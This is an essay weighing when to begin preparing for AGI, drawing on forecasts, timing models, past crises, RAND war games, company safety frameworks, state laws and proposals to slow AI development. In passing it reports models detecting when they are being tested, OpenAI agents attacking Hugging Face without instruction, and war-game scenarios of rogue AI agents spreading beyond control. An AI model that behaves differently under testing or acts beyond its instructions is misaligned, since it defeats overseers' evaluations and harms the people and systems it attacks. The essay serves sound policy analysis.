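Suppose the agency costs 2 units. If the government waits five years, it can earn about 4.5% a year on that money, which saves roughly 0.4 units. If there is a 15% chance that the AI arrives between years 5 and 10, and the agency would prevent 10% of the loss, starting now is worthwhile if the loss exceeds 0.4 / (0.15 × 0.10), or about 27 units. If a unit is $1 billion, that is less than 0.1% of annual US economic output. These inputs are illustrative, and the result is much more sensitive to some of them than others.

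| Change to the example | Starting now pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 27 units |
| 5% chance of arrival in years 5 to 10 | 80 units |
| 30% chance of arrival in years 5 to 10 | 13 units |
| The agency prevents 1% of the loss | 267 units |
| The agency prevents 30% of the loss | 9 units |
| Starting now costs 2 units more | 133 units |

Real forecasts differ less about this window than their headline dates suggest. The LEAP experts' answers imply roughly an 8% chance of AGI in a typical five-year period before 2039. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives about a 20% chance of "transformative AI" within five years and a 50% chance by 2038, which implies around 20% for the second five years. Ord uses the term for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the speed of scientific progress. The threshold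 is 50 units with the LEAP figure and 20 with Ord's. People disagree far more about whether an agency would prevent 1% of the loss or 30%.

The formula leaves out an advantage of waiting. People will know more about AI in five years, so an agency they design then may work better. Suppose the later agency would prevent 12% of the loss instead of 10%, and AGI has a 70% chance of arriving after year 10. Starting now then gains 15% × 10%, or 1.5% of the loss, and gives up 70% × 2%, or 1.4%. Because these nearly cancel, the threshold rises from 27 units to 400. If the later agency would prevent 13%, waiting is better however large the loss.

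That result assumes the government can't improve an agency once it exists. If the government could bring the early agency up to the later standard for one more unit, the threshold would fall to about 93 units. Whether people can revise early work may therefore matter more than when AGI arrives.

### Quick measures and long programmes

Some preparation takes much less than five years. An AI company can tighten its security within months, and a government can decide fairly quickly who would have the authority to stop a dangerous training run. Suppose a measure like this takes one year and prevents 3% of the loss. Starting it now instead of in five years makes a difference if AGI arrives between one and six years from now.

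| Belief | Chance of arrival in years 1 to 6 | Chance of arrival in years 5 to 10 | Expected loss prevented by starting the quick measure now | Expected loss prevented by starting the agency now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI probably soon | 70% | 15% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| AGI probably later | 15% | 20% | 0.45% | 2.0% |

The person who expects AGI soon gets more from the quick measure, although it is less than a third as effective as the agency. Someone certain that AGI will arrive in two years has no more reason to start a five-year programme than someone certain it is 40 years away. A long programme makes most sense to people who think AGI might arrive just after the programme finishes.

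### Work that has to happen in order

Some preparation consists of steps that people can't take at the same time. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord compares this to building a skyscraper, where each storey needs the one below it. Suppose a safety problem requires six years of steps that depend on one another, plus 24 years of work that several teams can share. Then

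years needed = 6 + 24 / number of teams

Four teams need 12 years and twelve teams need eight, but no number of teams can finish in less than six. A government that starts three years before AGI arrives therefore can't finish in time, however much it spends.

Ord was less sure of this argument than of any other in the essay. The examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. AI agents may also shorten the chain now, at least for research that people do on computers.

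Future AI systems will help less with steps that depend on legislatures and public agencies. Sarma and colleagues say that governments can wait for signs of job losses before activating support for workers, but would have to build the means of providing it beforehand. Retraining programmes, money for higher unemployment insurance, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs all take years of legislation and administration. The argument that some steps must be taken early because others depend on them is therefore stronger for institutions than for technical research.

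Ord had more confidence in other reasons to start early. A field working on the wrong problem gains more the sooner it changes course. Training and better organisation bring benefits for years. Recruitment can grow exponentially for a while, so an hour spent on it early might produce a hundred hours of work later. These are reasons to build up people and skills first, but they don't help much in deciding when to begin research on a specific danger.

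### Early effort is scarce

If AGI arrives in 2030, only people who are already working, or will be very soon, can prepare for it, whereas many others will also be able to help if it arrives in 2060. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models this. It assumes that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so each doubling of total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. One extra researcher is then worth twice as much in a field of 50 as in a field of 100.

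Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away:

value of early-aimed work / value of late-aimed work = A × B × C

A is how likely early arrival is relative to late arrival. B is how well today's researchers can aim their work at an early arrival relative to a late one. C is how much work the late problem will eventually receive relative to the early one. Estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had medians of 0.22 for A, 1.5 for B and 10 for C. Multiplying these medians makes work aimed at early arrival about 3.3 times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival, even though early arrival is less than a quarter as likely by the median estimate.

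In a second version, which counts only the further work that today's work attracts, work aimed at later scenarios is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the true figure to be between those of the two versions.

The exact ratios deserve little weight, because each median comes from only five to eight people. Multiplying the lowest estimates for A, B and C gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Since 2015, forecasts have also moved earlier, which raises A, but early effort has become less scarce. Ord recalls in the Forethought essay that ten years ago he did not know what "AI governance" meant, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. He thinks that people who work on AI risk professionally already give plenty of weight to early arrival, but that governments, academics and civil society still give it too little.

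### Whether a clear warning will come

Waiting would be safer if everyone could count on a clear warning with enough time left to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that no such warning will come. Grace (2021) explains the argument and disputes part of it.

Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people don't want to look frightened, so each takes the others' calm as a sign of safety. A fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that leaving won't look foolish. He expects no event before AGI itself to do the same for AI, so people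 who say they are waiting for better evidence may wait until it is too late.

Grace agrees that embarrassment makes people slower to act, but doubts that they need an alarm. People often ignore real fire alarms. In a rerun of the smoke experiment that added a ringing alarm, the person sitting with actors still stayed put. Societies usually respond to a danger as evidence builds up and a few people risk looking silly. *Beyond fire alarms*, which summarises Grace's argument, mentions climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons as risks that people came to take seriously without a single moment when worrying became acceptable.

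Events since then give both some support. As Yudkowsky predicted, the signs have remained disputable, and people still argue about whether AGI has already arrived. But concern has grown, including among AI researchers. Grace is probably right about how concern spreads, but that is reassuring only if concern spreads faster than AI improves, which isn't guaranteed.

### Lopsided costs

A common argument for starting early is that preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues write that if transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and governments were unprepared, companies might deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and regulators would have to improvise. If it did not arrive until 2050, a government that had prepared in the 2020s would have working tests and trained staff, which are useful anyway.

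They also set out the case against this reasoning. Premature regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers, and stop defenders from using AI against attackers. It can also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. These harms are easy to overlook next to a vivid catastrophe. If a catastrophe is bad enough, the argument for starting early also seems to justify any amount of spending on precautions.

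The formula p × r × L > c helps show where that last step goes wrong. A huge loss justifies a measure only if the measure reduces it. Suppose a new law is equally likely to cut the loss by 10% or to raise it by 10%, for example by driving research to less careful companies. Its expected effect on the loss is zero, so it isn't justified however large the loss is. The argument from lopsided costs therefore works best for measures that are unlikely to backfire. Sarma and colleagues apply it mainly to security and to testing AI systems before release, where they want governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.

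### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had helped start Google's deep learning research, said he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody had landed yet. On this view, people who prepare for a technology before they know how it will work are likely to solve the wrong problem.

Ord makes the objection more precisely in the 2014 essay, calling the difficulty "nearsightedness". Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that another danger mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that later tools make it easy. He thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

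But Ord assumed that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. He recommended spending the next decade mostly on choosing a direction and building up people and resources, then moving towards research on specific risks. That decade is over, and his median date for transformative AI is now 12 years away. By his reasoning, a larger share of today's effort should go to research on specific risks.

Ng's comparison also depends on speed. A colony on Mars would take generations to become overcrowded, giving its people time to respond as the population grew. AI has advanced much faster than that, and often faster than forecasters expected only months earlier. Researchers can also now test safety methods on models that already do some professional work, although nobody can be sure that AGI will resemble those models.

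This is still a good objection to detailed plans. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lizka argues that preparation could be nearly worthless if it assumes that earlier AI will not have changed the world by the time AGI arrives. By then governments might have far more political will to act, or safety researchers might be managing large automated projects. Lizka therefore thinks forecasting which changes AI will bring first is at least as important as improving forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

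Ord gave similar reasons in 2026 for keeping plans flexible. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may lead the field, China may make better chips, and public anger about unemployment may have made much stricter laws possible. A rule written around today's companies and training methods could be useless by then. A government department with staff who understand AI would probably still be useful, because the staff could learn about the new systems.

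### Two dilemmas about timing

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned after an AI safety summit in 2023, describes a related "evidence dilemma". AI can advance so suddenly that policymakers have to act before much scientific evidence exists. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Their report takes no position on which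 policies governments should adopt.

Collingridge worried mainly about losing control, because by the time people learn what is wrong with a technology, they can no longer fix it easily. In the evidence dilemma, the problem is that knowledge arrives more slowly than the technology changes. If a new generation of models appears every few months and a good study takes two years, hardly anyone still uses the systems it covers by the time it is finished. Waiting might then never produce evidence about current systems.

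Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, which is also the best answer to the worry that early rules will lock in mistakes. A legislature can write an expiry date into a law, although companies that benefit from the law will lobby to renew it. It can also require companies to report test results and accidents without committing to a particular theory of what AGI will be like. A ban or a detailed technical standard is harder to undo once companies have built their products around it.

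Someone loses out under any policy when evidence about risk is missing, and the choice of policy determines who. The 2025 report mentions some policies that require safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, and others that require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. The first kind leaves the public exposed while evidence is missing, whereas the second makes the developer wait and the public go without the model's benefits. Bengio and colleagues add that safety testing has become less reliable, because models now more often detect when they are being tested.

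### Present harms and lost trust

Money and attention spent preparing for AGI cannot go to problems that AI already causes, such as fraud, or to getting more benefit from AI. In the worked example, if other uses of the government's money would return three units of benefit for each unit spent, the loss would have to exceed 80 units, instead of 27, for starting the agency now to be worthwhile.

The same work often helps address both current harms and the risks of future AI. An agency that can test whether a model helps people break into computer systems is useful against both current criminals and more capable future AI, and so are secure hospitals and power grids. But research on controlling superhuman AI does little for the victims of this year's scams, and officials have limited time for AI. People who want early preparation should accept this tradeoff, and they have a stronger case for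 measures that also address current problems.

Early warnings can also damage the credibility of the people who give them. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a researcher who correctly gives a 1% chance that AI will come soon. In 99 cases out of 100 it doesn't, and in hindsight the chance will seem to have been close to zero. Twenty years of careful work may then look like a waste, and the public may be less willing to listen to the next warning.

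Ord thinks this may happen in 2027, because many people have heard of the AI 2027 scenario and many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction. Forecasters may mean a median when they name a year, but most people take it as a deadline after which they can complain. When Ord wrote in March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could match top experts at almost everything was four years away. That number leaves out most of his forecast, which gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next one, 13% during the one after that and 24% later.

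Forecasters can protect their credibility somewhat by giving ranges and by explaining why a danger with a 20% chance deserves action. Ord's example is a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Even if it doesn't erupt, the mayor would be right to plan an evacuation. People would lose much more trust if the mayor had announced that the eruption was certain and made everyone leave.

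### Measures that help on any timeline

One approach is to choose measures that would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or never. Sarma and colleagues recommend technical experts inside government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track trends, and international forums. They prefer these general capacities to measures that assume a particular kind of AI, because the capacities would still be useful if AI methods changed.

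Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion, although they expect AI to change the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* they recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They prefer this to restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because that would make society depend heavily on those companies never failing. They disagree with Sarma and colleagues about how seriously to take the possibility of early AGI, but both groups want governments to hire people who understand the technology.

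A government that funds only what is useful on every timeline can end up with a list of things that everyone already likes. Good cyber defences, for example, would not help much against an AI that could outwit the defenders. If some dangers come only with AI far more capable than today's, some of the necessary preparation will be useless until then, and this policy will leave it out.

### Plans tied to triggers

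Plans tied to triggers, sometimes called "if-then commitments", offer a way to handle the evidence dilemma, because people can agree on a demanding measure now and carry it out only if the evidence appears. AI companies' safety frameworks work this way, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A trigger agreed in advance could also serve as the fire alarm that Yudkowsky thinks is missing.

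A trigger has to go off early enough for the response to take effect. If AI's measured ability doubles every D months and the response takes T months, then

trigger level = danger level / 2^(T/D)

Suppose, only for illustration, that the danger begins when AI can complete software tasks that take a person a month, or 167 hours, and that the length of the tasks it can complete doubles every four months. A response that takes a year would then need to start when AI can complete 21-hour tasks. A response that takes five years would need to start when AI can complete tasks of about 18 seconds, a point it passed years ago. If the doubling time is seven months instead, the five-year response would need to start at 26-minute tasks, which AI can also already complete. Triggers therefore suit quick measures, while a programme that takes years may need to start long before anyone would call AI dangerous.

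When a trigger is close, people also dispute whether it has been met, as METR and Anthropic did over whether AI had doubled Anthropic's research speed. Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, but none of these events changed policy much on its own. Sarma and colleagues would use indicators to prompt a regular reassessment, since nobody can foresee what the right response will be.

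A reassessment is easier to get right than an automatic response, but also easier to postpone. A reasonable compromise is to make the first steps automatic and leave the rest to judgement. When a model scores above a set level on a test, for example, the company might have to let outside testers examine it and delay its release for 60 days while officials decide what to do next. The plan has to name who runs the test, because a company has an interest in reporting a result just below that level.

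### Acting as if AGI were imminent

A third policy is to assume that AGI is one or two years away. After METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project said it was incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow development of the most capable AI, according to thezvi. They want the companies to pause together first, and governments to reach an international agreement afterwards.

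One reason to slow AI down is to give slower kinds of preparation time to become useful. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving between years 3 and 5, a successful two-year pause would move that window to between years 5 and 7, when the agency in the worked example would be ready. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord supports a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until society decided to lift it, but he accepts that it could provoke a backlash, or let companies stockpile computing power and race ahead as soon as it ended.

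Assuming AGI is imminent also means giving up work that would take longer than the time left, such as Ord's examples of new research fields, doctorates, books and political movements. Ord distinguishes hedging, which means giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability, from betting on it. A safety campaigner who bets on early arrival may give up a principle to please whoever runs the government or the leading company this year, and regret it if different people are in charge when AGI comes.

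| Policy | If AGI arrives in 2 years | If it arrives in 8 years | If it arrives in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures useful on any timeline | Only what is already working helps | Most of it is ready | All of it is ready and has been useful meanwhile |
| Plans tied to triggers | They help if the response is quick | They help if the trigger leaves enough time | They cost little, if someone keeps them up to date |
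| Acting as if AGI were imminent | It helps most | Nobody has started the slow programmes | Much of the effort is wasted and trust suffers |

A government can combine policies from several rows. It can pay for the general measures now, set triggers for costly steps that it could take quickly, and add a few emergency measures in case AGI comes very soon. This nearly meets thezvi's demand for plans that work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later. The combination costs more than any one policy, though probably much less than a wrong bet on a single date. Ord recommends a similar mix for people who work on AI risk, in which individuals can specialise in early or late arrival as long as they don't all make the same choice.

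### When the date changes the choice

Some disagreements about dates hardly affect what to do now. A person who expects AGI in 2045 and one who expects it in 2065 should both want a government that can test AI systems, and both have time to help develop that ability. A person who expects AGI in 2028 and one who expects it in 2029 should both start with whatever they can finish within a year.

Whether advanced AI is two years away or ten strongly affects which preparations are worth starting. Ord gives the example of a European project to build an alternative to American advanced AI systems, which would be pointless to start with two years left but could be the most important thing to do with ten. The same is true of founding a research institute or training new specialists. Timing also matters for labour policy, because a government with 20 years can watch employment figures and adjust, while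 one with three may have to design income support before many people have lost their jobs.

A moderate chance that transformative AI arrives early need not rule out work that takes years to have an effect. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect. If transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving sooner, the book still has an 80% chance of being in time. If someone thinks the chance is 60%, the book is worth half as much, but it may still be better than anything else that person could do. The chance would have to be something like 95% before timing alone was nearly enough reason not to write the book.

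People who share a forecast can still disagree about preparation. Two officials who both give AGI a 15% chance of arriving between 2031 and 2036 will disagree about creating an agency now if one thinks it would prevent 10% of the harm and the other thinks it would mostly produce paperwork. A better forecast wouldn't settle their argument. They could learn more by having a small agency start work on today's models and seeing whether it finds problems that the companies that built them missed.

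## Past cases, exercises and preparations made so far

Some evidence about how much early preparation helps comes from older dangers and from the exercises and laws that people have already produced for AI.

### Four older dangers

Many programs written in the 20th century stored a year as two digits, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Engineers knew the cause and the exact deadline, but not how many systems would fail. Governments and companies spent years finding, repairing and testing faulty software, at an estimated worldwide cost of $300 billion to $600 billion. Little went wrong, though the United States lost data from some spy satellites for a few days, and a British hospital laboratory miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for about 150 pregnant women.

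In early 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. It seemed related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and experts privately put the chance of a new pandemic at about 2% to 20%. President Gerald Ford announced that the government would vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided about $135 million. The virus never spread beyond the base. Officials stopped the vaccinations in December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, because it was causing about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated.

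Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government in 1978, criticised officials for treating the production and use of the vaccine as a single decision. Because production takes months, the government could have made the vaccine immediately and then waited for a second outbreak before giving it to anyone.

An influenza pandemic topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19 (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, 2026). Britain had spent £424 million on Tamiflu, a drug that works only against influenza. A large government exercise in 2016 had found that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic, and officials had not finished acting on its recommendations when COVID-19 arrived.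 More than 200,000 people in the UK died. South Korea had prepared more generally and did better at first. After an outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015, it changed its law so that officials could approve new tests quickly, and they approved one about two weeks after the country's first COVID-19 case.

The fourth case is the closest to current proposals for slowing AI. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the work could create a dangerous microbe. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976 for the research it funded, and relaxed them within a few years as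 evidence of safety grew. Some experiments started months or years late and laboratories had to pay for containment, but the accidents the biologists feared did not happen.

| Case | How it resembles AI | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 repairs | Thousands of organisations had to fix their own systems | Everyone knew the cause and the date |
| 1976 swine flu | Officials had to act on a small chance of catastrophe | Doctors knew the disease and had a standard response |
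| Planning before COVID-19 | Officials expected a danger of roughly the right kind but planned for one version of it | Pandemics recur, so planners had past ones to study |
| Asilomar | Researchers slowed their own field before anyone was hurt | Few laboratories did the work, a public body paid for much of it, and hardly any revenue was at stake |

### Success or false alarm

After a quiet outcome, people find it hard to tell whether the preparation worked or the danger was never real. Suppose a danger has a 50% chance of being real, and preparation stops a real one 90% of the time. If nothing bad happens, the probability that the danger was real is

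(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%

The quiet outcome has changed the probability by only three percentage points. That outcome alone does not support remembering the year 2000 as either a hoax or a triumph.

Italy and Russia spent much less on year 2000 repairs than the United States and had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary. But both countries also relied less on old computers and used software that suppliers elsewhere had already fixed. The swine flu case is clearer. The vaccine can't have stopped the virus, which had disappeared months before the first vaccination.

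Comparisons will be harder for AI, because most countries use models from the same few companies. If those companies add safeguards and no disaster follows, there will be no unprotected country to compare them with. The best evidence would come from near misses recorded at the time, such as a dangerous ability that testers found and the developer fixed before release.

### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND runs "Day After AGI" exercises to find out what the US government would lack in an AI crisis. In each, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the senior officials who advise the president on national security. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future and gets worse, or changes direction, halfway through. Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by autumn 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

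*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learn that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support.

The players' advice depended on how much time they thought was left, and that depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give whoever had it first a decisive advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players also disagreed about the main danger. Those who feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Everyone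 had received the same briefing, so better intelligence about China would not have settled these disagreements. Players did want a way to check the company's claim, which the government would need however it defined AGI.

In a second scenario, Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and are spreading worldwide. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report four runs with 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former US officials and the rest analysts. Before players knew who was responsible, they could not agree on a response. An attack by China would be an act of war, but stopping a rogue AI would require China's rapid help, and they thought the government could not pursue both responses at once. They agreed more easily on measures that would be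 useful no matter who was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also thought the United States had no plan to find and shut down infected systems.

European officials had a similar problem in exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials faced a scenario where criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risk, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the state had backed the wrong company. Halfway through, a rival model appeared that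 anyone could download, so restricting the first developer no longer solved the problem.

These exercises can't show how likely such a crisis is, because every run begins with one. They are better evidence of which tools officials would need but lack. Britain's 2016 pandemic exercise exposed such gaps well, but the government was slow to act on the findings.

### Company frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks are the main preparations triggered by a model's capabilities. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its framework. About a week later the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for such ratings, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI. Another team could do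 the same work, but capability thresholds are of little use unless someone is responsible for checking whether models have reached them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed outside grading of these companies. In July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey. Anthropic received a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade on existential safety, which covers keeping control of very capable AI, was a D+. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels.

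The grades partly reflect the judges' views and what companies choose to publish. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk, several reviewers share its concerns, and four of the nine companies did not answer the survey. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that let customers add their own safeguards. The weakened pledges are stronger evidence than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. They suggest that companies are less willing to stop when a threshold is near than to promise to stop while it is distant, especially if competitors keep going.

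### Laws, bills and public testers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The financial news site The Paypers reports that it will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, give them 72 hours to report an incident and fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law also takes effect in 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

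These laws apply to companies based on their size and the compute they use, regardless of what their models can do, so it is easy to tell who has to comply. But the laws mostly require companies to disclose their own safety rules, so a company that weakens a pledge may only have to publish the weaker version.

None of the three major AI proposals in Congress has become law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities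 grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed.

Britain wants an international agreement first. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on November 30 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Countries could agree on principles like these within a year, but making them binding would take longer. The international panel whose report Smith summarises found that states agree little about the direction of AI governance.

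Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test advanced models. Both began by relying on agreements with companies, without legal power to demand access. Their results also have limits that legal access would not remove. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the report's warning of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test scores do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice.

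| Preparation | What sets it off | When it could start to help |
|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | A model's measured capability | Now, if the company keeps to them |
| Public testing institutes | A new model, if the company gives access | Now |
| California's incident reports | A serious incident | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A date | January 2027 |
| Illinois audits | A date | 2028 |
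| SAFE AI Act | A vote in Congress, then usually an 18-month wait | Mid-2028, if Congress passed it at the start of 2027 |
| Manchester Compact | Agreement between governments | Late 2027 at the earliest |

If AI overtakes the best human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, the measures in the last three rows will probably come too late to affect how that happens. If AGI arrives around 2050, closer to what the LEAP experts expect, there is time for all of them and several rounds of corrections. Most of the fastest measures depend on companies' goodwill.

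### How ready governments are

Mengesha and colleagues tested a way of planning that doesn't require a forecast. They collected scenarios in four classes: a small group seizing power with AI, loss of control over AI, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only familiar scenarios, they looked for ones with every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. Then, for each government capability, such as containing a model already in use, they asked whether it would apply, whether officials could use it in time and whether anything could replace it.

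In most cases a government could not use a capability in time unless it had prepared. Existing institutions could do more about biological attacks and cyberattacks than about loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute. If a response needs 12 things to work, and each has an independent 90% chance of working, the response succeeds 28% of the time.

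Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as tentative. They rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and relied on their own team's judgement. They also rated what a crisis would demand, without checking what any particular government has. Separately from the ratings, they point out that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, so a danger that officials expect in 2030 would not qualify until 2028. That rule would exclude most programmes that take five years to build.

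Other assessments reach similar conclusions by reviewing policy documents and evidence. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* examined Europe's awareness of AI progress, its competitive position and whether its current policies would hold up, and called the region "underprepared". It recommends that the European Commission order a report on AGI preparedness with as much political weight as Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the European economy. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, finds that the federal government is "not fully prepared" and blames pay caps, slow hiring and poor procurement. A United Nations scientific panel reported in July that the institutions needed for independent risk assessments "remain embryonic", according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

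None of these assessments measures readiness on a scale that someone could check against a later crisis. Such scales can also mislead. In 2019 an international index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, but both went on to have higher death rates from Covid-19 than many countries ranked below them.

### Slowing down to gain time

If preparation can't keep up with AI, people can also try to slow AI. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for this on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, partly because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports his estimate that within six to 12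 months, more capable agents with the same faults could take over large numbers of computers across the internet.

An Anthropic co-founder proposed three steps to pace AI development. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, for which they would need an exemption from US competition law. Finally, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps over a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his hope of gaining "an extra year or two" for safety research.

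How much a company must slow down to gain that time depends on how close the danger is. If critical capabilities are M months away at today's pace, and developers cut the pace to a fraction s of what it is now, then

extra months = M × (1/s − 1)

With 24 months left, cutting the pace by a third gains one year, and halving it gains two. By METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, halving the pace would only return the company to its speed before October 2025. But a company that slows down alone gains at most its lead over its nearest competitor. Infobae points out that only the first step binds Anthropic regardless of what others do, and that letting evaluators in is not the same as slowing down.

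Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised evaluators similar access at OpenAI. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan and that the companies were still raising money to build more capable systems.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal. The Next Web reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Their suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text:

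perplexity = 1 / (the typical probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

A model that typically gives the right word a 10% chance has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, published his company's figures on December 4 and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting text. This objection is serious because reinforcement learning produced much of the recent progress. A limit based on several private tests of real tasks would be harder to evade, though companies would have to agree on who keeps the tests.

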